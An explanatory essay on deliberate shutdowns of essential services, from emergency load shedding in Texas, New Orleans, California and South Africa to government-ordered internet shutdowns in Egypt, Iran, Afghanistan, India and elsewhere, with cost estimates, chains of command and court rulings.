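Economists price an outage with the value of lost load, an estimate of what each unit of undelivered electricity costs the people who go without it. The cuts in Texas lasted about 70 hours and peaked at 20,000 MW, so customers lost at most 1.4 million megawatt-hours (MWh). Assuming the average cut was 14,000 MW, they lost about 1 million MWh.

In 2021 Texas's market rules set the value of lost load at $9,000 per MWh, the same as the cap on wholesale prices. At that value, the cut cost about $9 billion. In 2024 the Public Utility Commission adopted a value of $35,000 per MWh after a survey of customers, which would put the cost at $35 billion.

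If the grid had collapsed and customers had gone without an average of 40,000 MW for a week while engineers rebuilt it, they would have lost 6.7 million MWh, worth $60 billion at the lower value and $235 billion at the higher one. Assuming the cut was sure to prevent this, it was worth making if the chance of collapse was above about 15 per cent. That threshold is the same at either value because the price per MWh cancels out, but it does depend on how long a collapse would have lasted. ERCOT's chief executive, Bill Magness, said afterwards that it might have been weeks or months. For a month-long collapse the threshold falls to about 3.5 per cent. At 1:51 a.m., with the timers running, a collapse was close to certain unless somebody cut demand.

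Even this blames the operators for too much, because it includes electricity that did not exist. ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generation for more than two days. Some customers were going to lose power whatever the control room did, and its orders mostly determined which ones. The orders themselves caused only the harm from cutting more than the shortage required, plus any harm from the way the utilities carried them out. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the outages cost the Texas economy $80 billion to $130 billion, but most of that loss came from frozen power stations and gas wells.

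Load shedding ought to be the easiest deliberate shutdown to defend. A grid operator in a shortage gives up very little by ordering a cut, because the grid could otherwise fail, and the operator can read the evidence for the cut on an instrument. The grounding of aircraft on 11 September 2001 was different because the aircraft could have kept flying.

### Who lost power

More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. The outages were supposed to rotate between areas, but many people's power stayed off. In a University of Houston survey, 69 per cent of residents on the ERCOT grid had lost electricity at some point that week, for an average of 42 hours.

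Utilities protect the lines that serve hospitals, police and fire stations, water works and some people who depend on medical equipment at home. Texas also had to reserve a quarter of demand for the automatic relays to cut. If demand is 70,000 MW and protected lines account for 30 per cent of it, 31,500 MW is left for manual cuts after the relays' quarter is set aside. A cut of 2,000 MW is 6 per cent of that, so each district loses power for an hour and a half a day if the utilities share the cut evenly. A cut of 20,000 MW is 63 per cent, so each district loses power for 15 hours a day even if the rotation works perfectly.

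FERC and NERC found that the utilities had designed their plans for much smaller cuts. Some had to disconnect lines reserved for the relays, which weakened the last defence against a collapse. A house that has been cold for hours also draws more power than usual when its power returns, so a utility that reconnected one district might have to disconnect two or more others. California had a far easier task in August 2020, when it was short by roughly 1,000 MW. According to ECOnews, its rotating outages lasted between 8 and 150 minutes per customer.

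The Texas blackouts looked unfairly distributed and probably were. Empty office towers in central Austin stayed lit because they shared circuits with protected buildings, while whole suburbs lost power. *Frozen Out in Texas* (Carvallo et al., 2021) compared nighttime satellite images of the state and found that areas with large minority populations were more than four times as likely to black out as predominantly white ones. The images don't show whether a utility cut the power or ice brought down a line, so they don't prove that the utilities' choices caused the disparity.

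The cuts also disrupted the fuel supply. Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and compressors, many of which run on electricity. Most of the production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on the protected lists. A site had to ask its utility for protection, and the state's application form excluded "field services", which may have discouraged some producers from applying. ERCOT ordered its cuts in megawatts and did not know which sites the utilities were switching off. As a result, some cuts reduced the gas supply, which reduced electricity generation and made more cuts necessary.

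Nobody knows how much this added, because ice was bringing down power lines to the same sites at the same time, and wells had begun to freeze about a week before the first order. But the risk was known. After a smaller freeze in 2011, FERC and NERC had recommended that utilities review which gas facilities needed protection. Texas made it law in June 2021, in a statute that also requires load-shedding drills every summer and winter. Federal regulators followed with FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024), issued three years to the day after the Texas cuts began. The order says it is essential to protect the gas facilities that feed power stations. The emergency standard took effect that October, according to Rohret's *U.S. Effective Dates for Future Reliability Standards*.

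At least 210 people died during the freeze, most from causes connected with the outages. The state later counted 246 deaths. Some people died of hypothermia and others of carbon monoxide poisoning, including a mother and her seven-year-old daughter. Many others had illnesses that the cold made worse. A collapse would very likely have killed more people, but that was no comfort to families who had gone three days without power so that others could keep theirs.

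### Who answered for it

By mid-March all three members of the Public Utility Commission had resigned or agreed to. ERCOT's board dismissed Magness on 3 March, and several of its directors, most of whom lived outside Texas, stepped down. The main complaints were that the state had not prepared its power stations for the cold, that the outages had not rotated between areas, and that nobody had warned the public how long they might last. Hardly anyone argued that the control room should have let the frequency fall instead of cutting power.

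The institutions fared better in court. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that ERCOT shares the state's immunity from lawsuits, and an appeals court ruled that power generators owed retail customers no duty to provide continuous electricity. In 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed nuisance claims against the utilities that had cut customers off, but let the plaintiffs try again to show gross negligence.

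While the cuts lasted, the Public Utility Commission had ERCOT hold the wholesale price of power at its $9,000 cap, reasoning that power was worth whatever disconnected customers would pay to get it back. Brazos Electric, the state's largest power cooperative, received a bill of about $2 billion and filed for bankruptcy. The legislature let utilities and cooperatives spread such debts over long-term bonds, which customers will be repaying through their bills for decades.

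### New Orleans, 25 May 2025

A far smaller cut showed how quickly people can turn against an order they don't understand. On a hot holiday Sunday in May 2025, the area around New Orleans had too few working power stations and transmission lines. MISO, which coordinates the grid there, said that eight generating units had broken down, four more were closed for planned work, and a tornado had knocked out a major transmission line. The missing units accounted for about 6,600 MW, according to figures reported by BIZ Magazine. At about 4 p.m., MISO's models showed that one more failure might start a cascade of outages. MISO told two utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to cut about 600 MW (a figure from the American Public Power Association) and ended the order at 8 p.m.

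About 100,000 Entergy customers lost power, more than half of them in New Orleans, according to *House Resolution No. 257* (Bayham, 2025), which asked a Louisiana legislative committee to investigate. Cleco customers across Lake Pontchartrain also lost power. Nobody had warned either company's customers. A consumer advocate quoted in Audacy's *Call for regulators to "demand transparency" about mandatory power outages* wanted the companies to disclose everything they knew about how the outages had happened.

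Entergy and MISO each pointed to the other's part in the outage. In *A message to customers in South Louisiana*, Entergy conceded that the outage "was not executed in a satisfactory way" but stressed that MISO had ordered it. The Center Square's *MISO addresses New Orleans outage, defends decision* reports that MISO defended the order before the New Orleans City Council as a last resort and named two offline Entergy nuclear plants among the causes. Entergy said the plants had not been a major factor, according to RTO Insider's *MISO*. The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that MISO decides how much to cut while the local utilities decide where, and that the public did not know how the utilities chose. Cuts are fast when one body can order them and others must obey, but this arrangement also makes it hard for customers to tell who is to blame.

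Eric Skrmetta, one of Louisiana's elected utility regulators, asked about factories that pay less for electricity in return for agreeing to go without it in an emergency. If the utilities had not interrupted them, he asked, "why am I giving them those discounts?" Regulators moved to subpoena MISO's officials, according to The Hayride's *Louisiana utility regulators to subpoena MISO officials about load shedding*.

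The order was easy to justify by the cost test. Cutting 600 MW for four hours withholds 2,400 MWh, worth about $22 million at $9,000 per MWh or $84 million at $35,000. If a cascade would have cost $2 billion, the cut was worthwhile as long as the probability of one was at least about 1 per cent, or 4 per cent at the higher value. The order was harder to justify to the public because the evidence for it was a computer model's prediction of what would happen if something else failed. Millions of people in Texas could feel the emergency for themselves, but people in New Orleans only noticed that their air conditioning stopped for four hours on a sunny afternoon.

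Ukraine has since made much larger cuts. After Russian strikes on its power stations in autumn 2025, its grid operator rotated outages across most of the country. The United States came close to a bigger cut in July 2026, when the grid operator for 14 central states declared its highest level of alert after several power stations failed in a heat wave. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Grid operator in US central states warns of potential rolling blackouts* that the operator did not have to order any cuts. The next day, the energy secretary issued an emergency order to reduce the risk of blackouts, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026).

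Officials have also begun to look for customers who can go without power more easily than households can. In October 2026, a federal order let a power distributor direct very large customers to switch to their own backup supplies (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Texas has a law for disconnecting data centres in an emergency.

### Cutting power to prevent fires

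California utilities sometimes cut power to prevent wildfires, even when there is plenty of electricity. High winds can snap a line or blow a branch onto it, and in dry country the sparks can start a fire. In a safety power shutoff, the utility switches off the lines in advance. State regulators accepted in 2012 that a utility's general duty to run a safe system allowed these shutoffs, and in 2018 they extended their shutoff rules to all the large private utilities.

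Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, warned customers of a possible shutoff in November 2018 but decided against it. One of its transmission lines then started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The company filed for bankruptcy two months later. It was much less hesitant in October 2019, when it cut off about 730,000 homes and businesses from 9 October and more than 900,000 from 26 October. Some customers had hardly a break between shutoffs.

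PG&E did this badly. Its website crashed when people needed the maps, and over that autumn's shutoffs it failed to warn tens of thousands of customers, including more than a thousand on the special rate for people with medical needs. Its chief executive, Bill Johnson, told regulators that shutoffs might be needed for another ten years.

The shutoffs were much less clearly worthwhile than those in Texas. Michael Wara, an energy lawyer at Stanford, put the possible cost of the first one at up to $2.5 billion. The Camp Fire did about $16.5 billion of damage. At Wara's upper estimate, a shutoff that was sure to prevent a fire like it would be worth the cost if the chance of that fire was otherwise more than about 15 per cent, before counting lives. After the first shutoff, PG&E's inspectors found more than 100 places where wind had damaged its equipment or blown something onto it. Each might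 have caused a fire if the line had been live, though most fires stay small. The shutoffs also missed some dangerous lines. On 23 October PG&E switched off local lines in Sonoma County but left a high-voltage transmission line running, and that line started the Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings.

PG&E's incentives differed from the public's. Under California law, a utility can be liable for damage from a fire its equipment starts even if it was not negligent. When PG&E shut off power, its customers bore most of the losses, and the state Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 that they could not sue it for negligence over shutoffs that regulators had authorised. A company liable for fires but not for outages will cut power too readily, while the reverse would make it too reluctant.

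In 2020 California regulators required utilities to restore power within 24 hours of the danger passing where possible, and to provide centres where people could charge medical devices. In 2021 they found that the three big utilities had failed in 2019 to weigh the harm of a shutoff against the harm of a fire, and barred them from recovering revenue lost in future shutoffs until they did better. Regulators also fined PG&E $106 million, of which it had already paid $86 million as credits on customers' bills. The company installed more switches and weather stations so that it could cut off smaller areas. It cut off about 2 million customers in 2019, 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021, counting each customer once per shutoff. Milder weather also contributed to the decline.

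### South Africa's timetable

South Africa made load shedding routine. Its state-owned power company, Eskom, has been short of working power stations on and off since 2007, and it announces the size of the cuts in stages. Stage 1 means a cut of up to 1,000 MW, stage 2 up to 2,000 MW, and so on to stage 8. Eskom and the municipalities divide the country into blocks and publish a timetable showing when each block loses power at each stage, and people check it on a phone app. Each outage usually lasts two hours, though in some places it lasts four.

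Stage 6 cuts roughly a fifth of South Africa's peak demand, fairly close to the share that left Texas utilities unable to rotate outages. South Africa could sustain it for weeks because its utilities had years of practice and customers knew what to expect. Eskom was also managing a chronic shortage that it could often foresee hours or days ahead, while ERCOT had only minutes of warning.

The cuts were expensive even with a timetable. In 2023, the worst year, South Africa had load shedding on more than 300 days, and the country's central bank estimated that a day at stage 6 cost the economy as much as 899 million rand, or nearly $50 million. People who could afford their own power supply bought one, and rooftop solar capacity more than quadrupled between March 2022 and June 2023, according to Eskom's figures. *Underpowered* (Aidoo and Briggs, 2019) argues that rolling blackouts in Africa hurt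 the poor disproportionately, and an equal timetable does not prevent that if only some households own batteries.

It also did not settle who should be exempt. In December 2023 a court in Pretoria ordered the government to keep power on at public hospitals, schools and police stations, and the government appealed. Every exemption leaves fewer lines to share the cut, as had happened in Texas. Regular load shedding stopped in March 2024 after Eskom repaired enough of its power stations, though it returned briefly in 2025.

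### Do voters punish planned cuts?

Election results alone do not show a consistent political penalty for power cuts. South Africa's governing party, the African National Congress, fell from 57.5 per cent of the vote to 40 per cent in May 2024 and lost its majority for the first time, two months after the cuts had stopped. California's voters removed Governor Gray Davis in 2003, two years after rolling blackouts, but they were also angry about a budget deficit and a tax on cars. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas during the freeze, won re-election in 2022 by 11 points. In Ecuador, where a drought led to outages of up to 14 hours a day in late 2024, President Daniel Noboa won re-election the following April.

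The best evidence on blame comes from California's fire shutoffs. *The effect of public safety power shut-offs on climate change attitudes and behavioural intentions* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) surveyed people who lost power in 2019 and matched them with people in similar neighbourhoods who kept it. Respondents blamed their utility rather than local, state or federal government. Losing power made them more likely to plan to buy a generator but did not change their willingness to pay for measures against wildfires. The finding on blame is encouraging for politicians, but PG&E was an easy company to blame because it was bankrupt, its lines had recently started a fire that destroyed a town, and it had made the decision to cut power itself. Where the state owns the utility, as in South Africa, voters have less reason to distinguish the utility from the government.

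Politicians behave as though voters mind power cuts. In India, outages are common and state governments control much of the electricity supply. *Election cycles and electricity provision* (Baskaran, Min and Uppal, 2015) used satellite images to measure how brightly constituencies were lit at night around special elections, most of which were unplanned because they followed the death of a sitting member. The lights got brighter before the vote, especially where the governing party held the seat or the last contest had been close. These constituencies got no more electricity than others over the full electoral term, so the governments had only moved the outages away from the election.

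## How governments cut off the internet

A government shuts down the internet by ordering the companies that run the networks to cut service, much as ERCOT ordered utilities to shed load. But ERCOT could justify its orders by pointing to the grid's falling frequency. A government that cuts off the internet during a protest or an election has no comparable measurement, and it often gives no reason at all.

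### From the official to the operator

Uganda's shutdown in January 2026 shows the usual chain of command. Two days before a presidential election, the Uganda Communications Commission, which licenses the country's telecommunications companies, told the mobile networks to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. The authorities had called talk of a shutdown false as late as 5 January. Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026), a review by a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, shows Ugandan traffic falling almost to zero at 6 p.m. and staying there for four days, until after officials had declared the incumbent, Yoweri Museveni, the winner. The commission announced full restoration on 26 January.

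The legal power behind such an instruction varies. Operators need a licence to use radio spectrum and sell service, and many licences let the state suspend service on security grounds. Telecommunications laws often contain a similar power. Five days after their coup in February 2021, Myanmar's generals used such a law to tell mobile operators to stop carrying data. Some governments use emergency or security law instead. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio) describes how Panama cut off a province's internet for nearly two weeks in June 2025 during a state of emergency, and how Papua New Guinea's police minister used a new national security law to block Facebook for two days.

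Other governments cite no law. When the Republic of Congo voted in March 2026, the country's internet traffic fell to near zero for about 60 hours, and the authorities never explained why. Authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the 64 shutdowns that Rosson and Anthonio link to protests and political instability in 2025.

### What the operator does

The internet consists of thousands of separately run networks. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and routers elsewhere use these announcements to decide where to send data. If an operator withdraws its announcements, routers abroad have no path to its customers. This method is quick, but it disconnects banks and ministries as well as protesters.

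Alternatively, an operator can keep announcing its routes and discard the traffic at the border, letting through only what the government has approved. This takes more equipment and preparation. Iran withdrew routes in 2019 but had switched mainly to filtering by June 2025, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). (IODA is a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology that detects outages by, among other things, sending signals to devices around the world and counting the replies.)

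Mobile operators can also switch off data in particular districts or at particular hours while calls and fixed lines keep working. In autumn 2022, Iran cut mobile data at night for around two weeks, about 100 hours in total, which spared businesses with fixed connections. A subtler method is to slow traffic. Togo's authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September 2025, so it was still on but almost useless while people were awake.

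### Egypt, January 2011

Protests against President Hosni Mubarak began on Tuesday 25 January 2011. The authorities blocked Twitter that day and Facebook soon afterwards, but organisers were planning much larger marches for Friday.

Shortly after midnight on Friday 28 January, Renesys, an American company that monitored internet routing, saw Egypt's networks begin to disappear. Telecom Egypt, the state-controlled former monopoly, started withdrawing its routes at 12:12 a.m. Raya followed a minute later, Link Egypt at 12:17, Etisalat Misr at 12:19 and Internet Egypt at 12:25. By 12:34 about 3,500 routes had gone, and nearly all of the country's networks were unreachable from abroad. James Cowie of Renesys thought the gaps looked as if the companies were getting phone calls one after another, whereas an automatic switch would have cut them all off at once.

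The cables that carry much of the traffic between Europe and Asia across Egypt still worked, and that traffic kept flowing while the country was cut off.

One provider, Noor Group, stayed online until late in the evening of Monday 31 January. Its customers included the Egyptian stock exchange, and observers guessed that the government had spared it to protect the financial sector. The exchange did not open for trading that week, which weakens that explanation.

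The order also covered mobile phones. Vodafone said the authorities had told all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, and that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. A 2003 telecommunications law allowed the state to take control of any operator's network and call up its technical staff in a disaster or on grounds of national security. Voice calls returned after about a day, but text messaging took longer. In the meantime, the authorities used their emergency powers to make the mobile companies send texts supporting the government, despite Vodafone's protests.

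The providers began announcing their routes again at about 11:30 a.m. on Wednesday 2 February, five days and eleven hours after the first withdrawal. Egypt met two of the conditions for feasibility: the government could give the order, and the operators obeyed it. But the government could not keep the country offline for even a week, and Mubarak still resigned nine days after the routes began to return.

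### Why operators obey

Vodafone gave a practical reason for complying as well as a legal one. It said the Egyptian authorities could have closed its network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore. A company that refuses in that position still cannot keep its customers online. It can also lose its licence and equipment, and its local staff can go to prison.

Iran has shown that an executive can lose his job for merely delaying a shutdown. On 8 January 2026, the authorities ordered a national communications shutdown during mass protests. Bloomberg's *MTN’s Iran troubles deepen with CEO ousted over shutdown delay* (2026) reports that Alireza Rafiei, the chief executive of the mobile operator Irancell, took about two hours to block phone calls. Amir Rashidi, an Iranian digital rights expert, told L'Orient Today that the delay was probably between an hour and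 an hour and a half. Irancell's majority shareholders, who have direct ties to the security forces, replaced Rafiei with a military veteran without telling MTN, the South African company that owns the other 49 per cent. CTV News reported that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the company had disobeyed orders.

The people running Iran's other networks probably understood the message. But the government needed Irancell's cooperation to switch off the domestic mobile network, according to Bloomberg, even though it controls other parts of the infrastructure directly. One executive could therefore delay part of a national shutdown by an hour or two, but could not stop it.

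### Why some countries are easy to cut off

Security researcher Bruce Schneier and Zach Rosson of the digital rights organisation Access Now argue in *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that a shutdown is easier where the infrastructure is more centralised. If a country has one mobile company, or two cables to the outside world, the government needs to contact very few people to cut off access. They think a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States because it has so many networks and connections abroad.

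In 2012 Renesys counted 61 countries and territories where only one or two companies connected domestic networks to the rest of the world. Iran is close to this pattern despite its size. Madory (2026) explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*, an analysis for the network-monitoring company Kentik, that Iran's international traffic passes through two gateways. One is a research institute that mainly serves universities. The other, the state's Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, handles the vast majority of the traffic.

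Licensing creates a second chokepoint inside the country. If three companies run thousands of mobile masts, the government needs to persuade only those three companies to shut them off.

Satellite internet avoids both chokepoints because a customer's dish connects to a satellite that the government does not control. Syria and the Houthi authorities in Yemen responded by confiscating dishes in 2025. Iran has passed a law that treats using Starlink, the largest such service, as espionage punishable by death, and it has jammed the signal in some cities. These measures take far more work than calling a few companies, and activists have continued to smuggle in dishes. But Madory points out that no amount of smuggling could reconnect Iran's 90 million people.

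### India's suspension rules

India has written down more of its chain of command for shutdowns than most countries that cut off the internet. Until 2017, local magistrates often ordered shutdowns under a section of the criminal procedure code meant for preventing public disorder. In August that year, the central government issued the Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services Rules under an 1885 telegraph law.

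Ordinarily, only the home secretary of the central government or of a state, both senior civil servants, can sign a shutdown order. In unavoidable circumstances, an authorised officer of at least joint secretary rank may sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours. The order must give reasons. A police officer of superintendent rank or above delivers it to each telecommunications company's nominated officer, and the company switches off the service, usually mobile data in one or more districts.

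A copy of the order goes to a review committee by the next working day. At state level, its members are the chief secretary (the state's most senior civil servant), the law secretary and one other secretary. The committee has five working days to meet and record whether the order met the legal test of a public emergency or a threat to public safety. The 2017 rules did not expressly give it the power to cancel an order that failed the test.

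A 2020 amendment limited each order to 15 days. In November 2024, new rules under the Telecommunications Act of 2023 replaced the old ones. They kept the signatories, the 24-hour confirmation, the 15-day limit and a review committee of civil servants. They also required orders to be published, as the Supreme Court had already done in 2020.

On paper, this is a good example of standing authority with limits, because it names who decides and sets an expiry date. In practice, the review often comes too late to matter, because the committee has five working days and shutdowns usually end sooner. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* found that 70.8 per cent of shutdowns lasted a day or less, based on records in which India accounts for nearly half of all events.

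One weakness of the time limit is that officials can sign another order when the first runs out. During ethnic violence in 2023, the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of May to December through more than 40 consecutive orders. Each time an order expired, someone had to decide again, but it was the same official, and no legislature had to vote.

Local magistrates have also kept their older powers. In December 2025, officials in Jammu and Kashmir used the successor to the public-order section to impose a two-month ban on unauthorised virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks.

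### Afghanistan, autumn 2025

In mid-September 2025 the Taliban government began cutting off fibre-optic internet in Afghanistan, first in the northern province of Balkh and then in several other provinces. A provincial spokesman said the Taliban's supreme leader had ordered the Balkh shutdown. The stated aim was to prevent immorality. Mobile data still worked at first.

On 29 September it cut off the whole country. NetBlocks, a monitoring organisation in London, measured connectivity at about 1 per cent of its usual level. Phone calls failed too, because the mobile networks relied on the same fibre. The shutdown affected about 43 million people and lasted about 48 hours. Schneier on Security describes how it grounded flights, interrupted banking, and cut off emergency communications for communities still recovering from an earthquake.

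Taliban officials denied there was a ban and told journalists that old cables needed replacing. When service returned on 1 October, a source close to the government told the BBC that the prime minister had ordered it back on. If so, another part of the government reversed the supreme leader's policy after two days.

Afghanistan was poorly placed to sustain such an order because it had no separate domestic network to keep banks, airports and ministries working while the public was offline. The state had cut off its own services along with everyone else's, so its officials felt the effects almost immediately. Iran had spent more than a decade trying to avoid this problem.

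### Iran, 2026

Around 2012 Iran began building the National Information Network, a domestic internet meant to keep the country running when the state cuts its links abroad. The government tested it severely in 2026 by cutting off access to the global internet twice.

On the afternoon of 8 January, eleven days into protests over living costs, Iran's state gateway began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, a newer form of internet address. This hardly affected users, because IPv6 normally carries less than 1 per cent of the traffic into the country. The main traffic started to fall at 8 p.m. and had almost stopped by 10:15 p.m. Madory found that the great majority of Iran's IPv4 routes, which carry nearly everything else, stayed up throughout. If Iran had withdrawn those too, it would have been as unreachable as Egypt was in 2011, and the government could not have let anyone through.

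Iran's shutdown at first cut off almost everyone. It brought down the domestic network as well as the "white SIM cards" that give trusted users unfiltered access. IODA, citing an Iranian research group, interprets this as a sign that the shutdown was rushed. Approved services on the domestic network began to recover around 18 January, and global connections recovered more strongly from 27 January. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) puts the shutdown at nearly 20 days.

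The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February, and at about 10:30 that morning the Iranian government again cut off access to the global internet. Traffic fell to well under 1 per cent of previous levels, according to Cloudflare. This time the domestic network kept running, and the government had a better system for making exceptions. IPinfo (2026) surveyed the Iranian networks still reachable from abroad and found that they included state infrastructure, academic institutions and certain commercial cloud providers.

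Exceptions to the shutdown grew. In March, a spokesperson for Iran's government said that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". In April, the government officially launched "Internet Pro", a paid service with far fewer restrictions. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) reports that the National Security Council had approved the service for selected groups, including technology firms, start-ups, vetted traders and businesses in the Chamber of Commerce.

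Madory argues in *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026) that such exceptions can relieve the pressure on a government to end a shutdown. This is probably a large part of why Iran could sustain its shutdown for three months, while Afghanistan ended its own after two days. The businesses best able to lobby against Iran's shutdown could buy exemptions, while small traders who sold food or clothing through social media could not. The war must also have helped, since it gave the government a security argument it had lacked in January. Iran's shutdown was the longest national one since Libya's in 2011, which lasted nearly six months in a country with about a fifteenth of Iran's population.

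Ending Iran's shutdown took a political fight, which Filterwatch, a group that monitors Iranian censorship, documents day by day in *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026). Several councils share authority over the country's internet. On 12 May President Masoud Pezeshkian set up a special committee under his first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref. Eleven of its 15 members met on 25 May and voted 9–2 to restore access. The communications minister announced the next day that restoration had begun on the president's directive, 88 days after the cut.

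Four complainants, including a member of the rival Supreme Council of Cyberspace, had gone to court, and within hours a judge suspended the resolution that had created the committee. The government carried on, saying that the committee drew its authority from the Supreme National Security Council, which outranks the Cyberspace council. It also published a poll in which only 8.2 per cent of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions as they were.

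Iranians got their internet back gradually. Traffic was at 40 per cent of its earlier level on 27 May, rose as high as 90 per cent, then settled at around 59 per cent, close to its level between the two shutdowns, according to Cloudflare's review *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026). Filterwatch found that many more devices were connecting but that each exchanged very little data, and concluded that the authorities were deliberately holding back traffic while appearing to restore it. Behzad Akbari, the chief executive of the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company, blamed the length of the disruption and asked for patience. By September the authorities had restored international access to its level before the latest restrictions, according to *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, a report by the regional news site Vesti.az. Aref was by then saying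 that filtering harmed Iran's own security because it had driven so many people to VPNs.

### Counting shutdowns

Access Now and its #KeepItOn coalition documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had 95 and India had 65, India's lowest figure since 2017. Armed conflict triggered 125 of the shutdowns, more than any other cause.

These totals are useful, but they don't show how often governments cut off the internet or for how long. Access Now counts any deliberate disruption that lasts more than an hour and makes communications effectively unusable for a particular population or place. It treats a series of cuts as one shutdown if they follow from one decision. In 2025 Iraq cut off the internet 52 times to stop students cheating in exams, 36 times nationwide and 16 times in its Kurdistan region. Access Now counts these cuts as six shutdowns,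 one for each exam period, and will count Iran's 88 days as one.

The definition of a shutdown is also broad. It includes blocks on individual messaging and social media platforms, of which there were 94 in 2025, and the 14 hours that TikTok was offline in the United States that January. It also includes air strikes and cyberattacks that knock out an opponent's networks, although the people in charge of those networks didn't decide to shut them down.

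The count also misses many shutdowns. India's total is high partly because its authorities have to publish their orders. In Myanmar, the army has probably imposed hundreds of local shutdowns that nobody could verify. Russian authorities have cut mobile internet in almost every region since May 2025, saying this hinders Ukrainian drones. The coalition's partners report hundreds to thousands of these disruptions, but the database so far lists 17 shutdowns that Russia imposed at home in 2025.

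The rise from 2024 to 2025 is therefore weak evidence of a trend on its own. The rise was nine shutdowns, and the coalition had already revised its 2024 total by eight, from the 296 that Schneier and Rosson gave in late 2025 to 304. The coalition also counts a shutdown again if it continues into a new year, and 54 carried over from 2024 into 2025. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) reports that 75 carried over into 2026. That increase is better evidence that governments are leaving restrictions in place for longer.

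The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access, keeps a separate and narrower record of 916 shutdowns in 61 countries between 2019 and 2025. Its *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) lists more than twice as many shutdowns in India as in Iraq, which ranks second, but almost all of India's were regional. Across all countries, 95.4 per cent of shutdowns ended within 30 days.

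## How internet shutdowns are justified, challenged and priced

When Access Now links a shutdown to armed conflict, it is describing what was happening at the time, and the government may have given a different reason or none. Governments that give a reason mostly cite public order, fair elections, exam cheating or national security.

### Stated reasons and recorded triggers

Governments' stated reasons for shutdowns are most credible for exams. Access Now recorded 11 exam shutdowns in six countries in 2025, and they follow the exam timetable so closely that few people doubt the motive. The dispute is over whether they are proportionate. Sudan switched off mobile internet nationwide for part of its exam period in July, in the middle of a civil war. Jordan blocked only messaging apps, for at most 90 minutes at a time and only from a few phone masts near exam centres, according to Top10VPN's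 *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*. If Jordan's method stops most of the cheating, the extra cost of a national shutdown can be justified only by preventing the little that remains.

Justifications based on public order and national security are harder to check. Rosson and Anthonio found that authorities who acknowledged a shutdown during a protest said it protected security or public safety. Most of these shutdowns coincided with protests against the government or by opposition parties. The official reason could still be true, because such protests can turn violent, but a government is a poor judge of whether protesters who want to remove it are dangerous.

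Elections led to 12 shutdowns in eight countries, and six of those shutdowns also coincided with protests over the vote. Much of Cameroon lost internet service for 17 hours on 23 October 2025, while officials were counting votes. The Central African Republic, which connects through Cameroon, lost service too. Two operators blamed a fault where an undersea cable comes ashore, but Rosson and Anthonio suspect tampering because the connection came back so quickly.

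Many governments say nothing about their shutdowns, and outside India they left most of the protest shutdowns in 2025 unacknowledged. Schneier on Security lists major shutdowns in Tanzania, Cameroon, Pakistan and Nigeria in the last months of 2025, along with Afghanistan's, and reports that all but one came without an official justification. I know of no reliable figure for all shutdowns worldwide. Top10VPN ranks "information control" as the most common justification of 2025, but that is an observer's label, and governments in that category typically said they were acting for security.

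### Two rulings about who had the power

On 15 January 2019, the second day of a national strike, Zimbabwe's operators cut off the internet. The largest, Econet, told customers it was acting on a warrant from the minister of state for national security and that the matter was beyond its control. Lawyers and a media freedom group went to the High Court the next day. They argued that the law behind the warrant allowed the state to intercept communications but not to suspend them, and that it violated the constitution.

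The judge did not rule on those arguments. Kubatana's *The Internet Shutdown* (2019) explains that the president had kept the administration of that law for himself, so the minister had no power to sign anything under it. The government's lawyers had no answer to this point. On 21 January the judge suspended the minister's directives and ordered the operators to resume full service, which they did that day.

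The ruling ended the shutdown but did little to prevent another one. In statements that week, the government maintained that the law allowed shutdowns if the right official ordered them. The president of the Internet Society's Zimbabwe chapter told Global Voices (2019) that he expected the order for a future shutdown to come from the "correct" office.

The court of ECOWAS, the West African economic bloc, went a little further in a case against Togo. In September 2017, during protests for presidential term limits, Togo cut off the internet but allegedly kept diplomatic and government services connected. Seven organisations and a journalist sued. Togo replied that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it had feared a civil war.

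In *Amnesty International Togo v. The Togolese Republic* (2020), the court accepted national security as a legitimate defence in principle. It also held that internet access is not strictly a fundamental right, but that states must protect it because free expression now depends on it. A state can therefore interrupt access only under a law that sets out the grounds. Togo lost because it could not point to such a law, so the court did not have to decide whether there had been a real risk of civil war.

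The court ordered Togo to pay each applicant 2 million CFA francs, about $27,000 for all eight. The applicants had estimated that the shutdown cost the economy $1.8 million. A government that expects to pay 1.5 per cent of the estimated damage, nearly three years later, has little financial reason to avoid a shutdown. The court also told Togo to prevent another shutdown and pass suitable laws, but refused to condemn a draft law that the applicants said would let the government shut down the internet at will. The authorities slowed the internet daily during new protests in 2025, and also blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram and YouTube, some for as long as three months.

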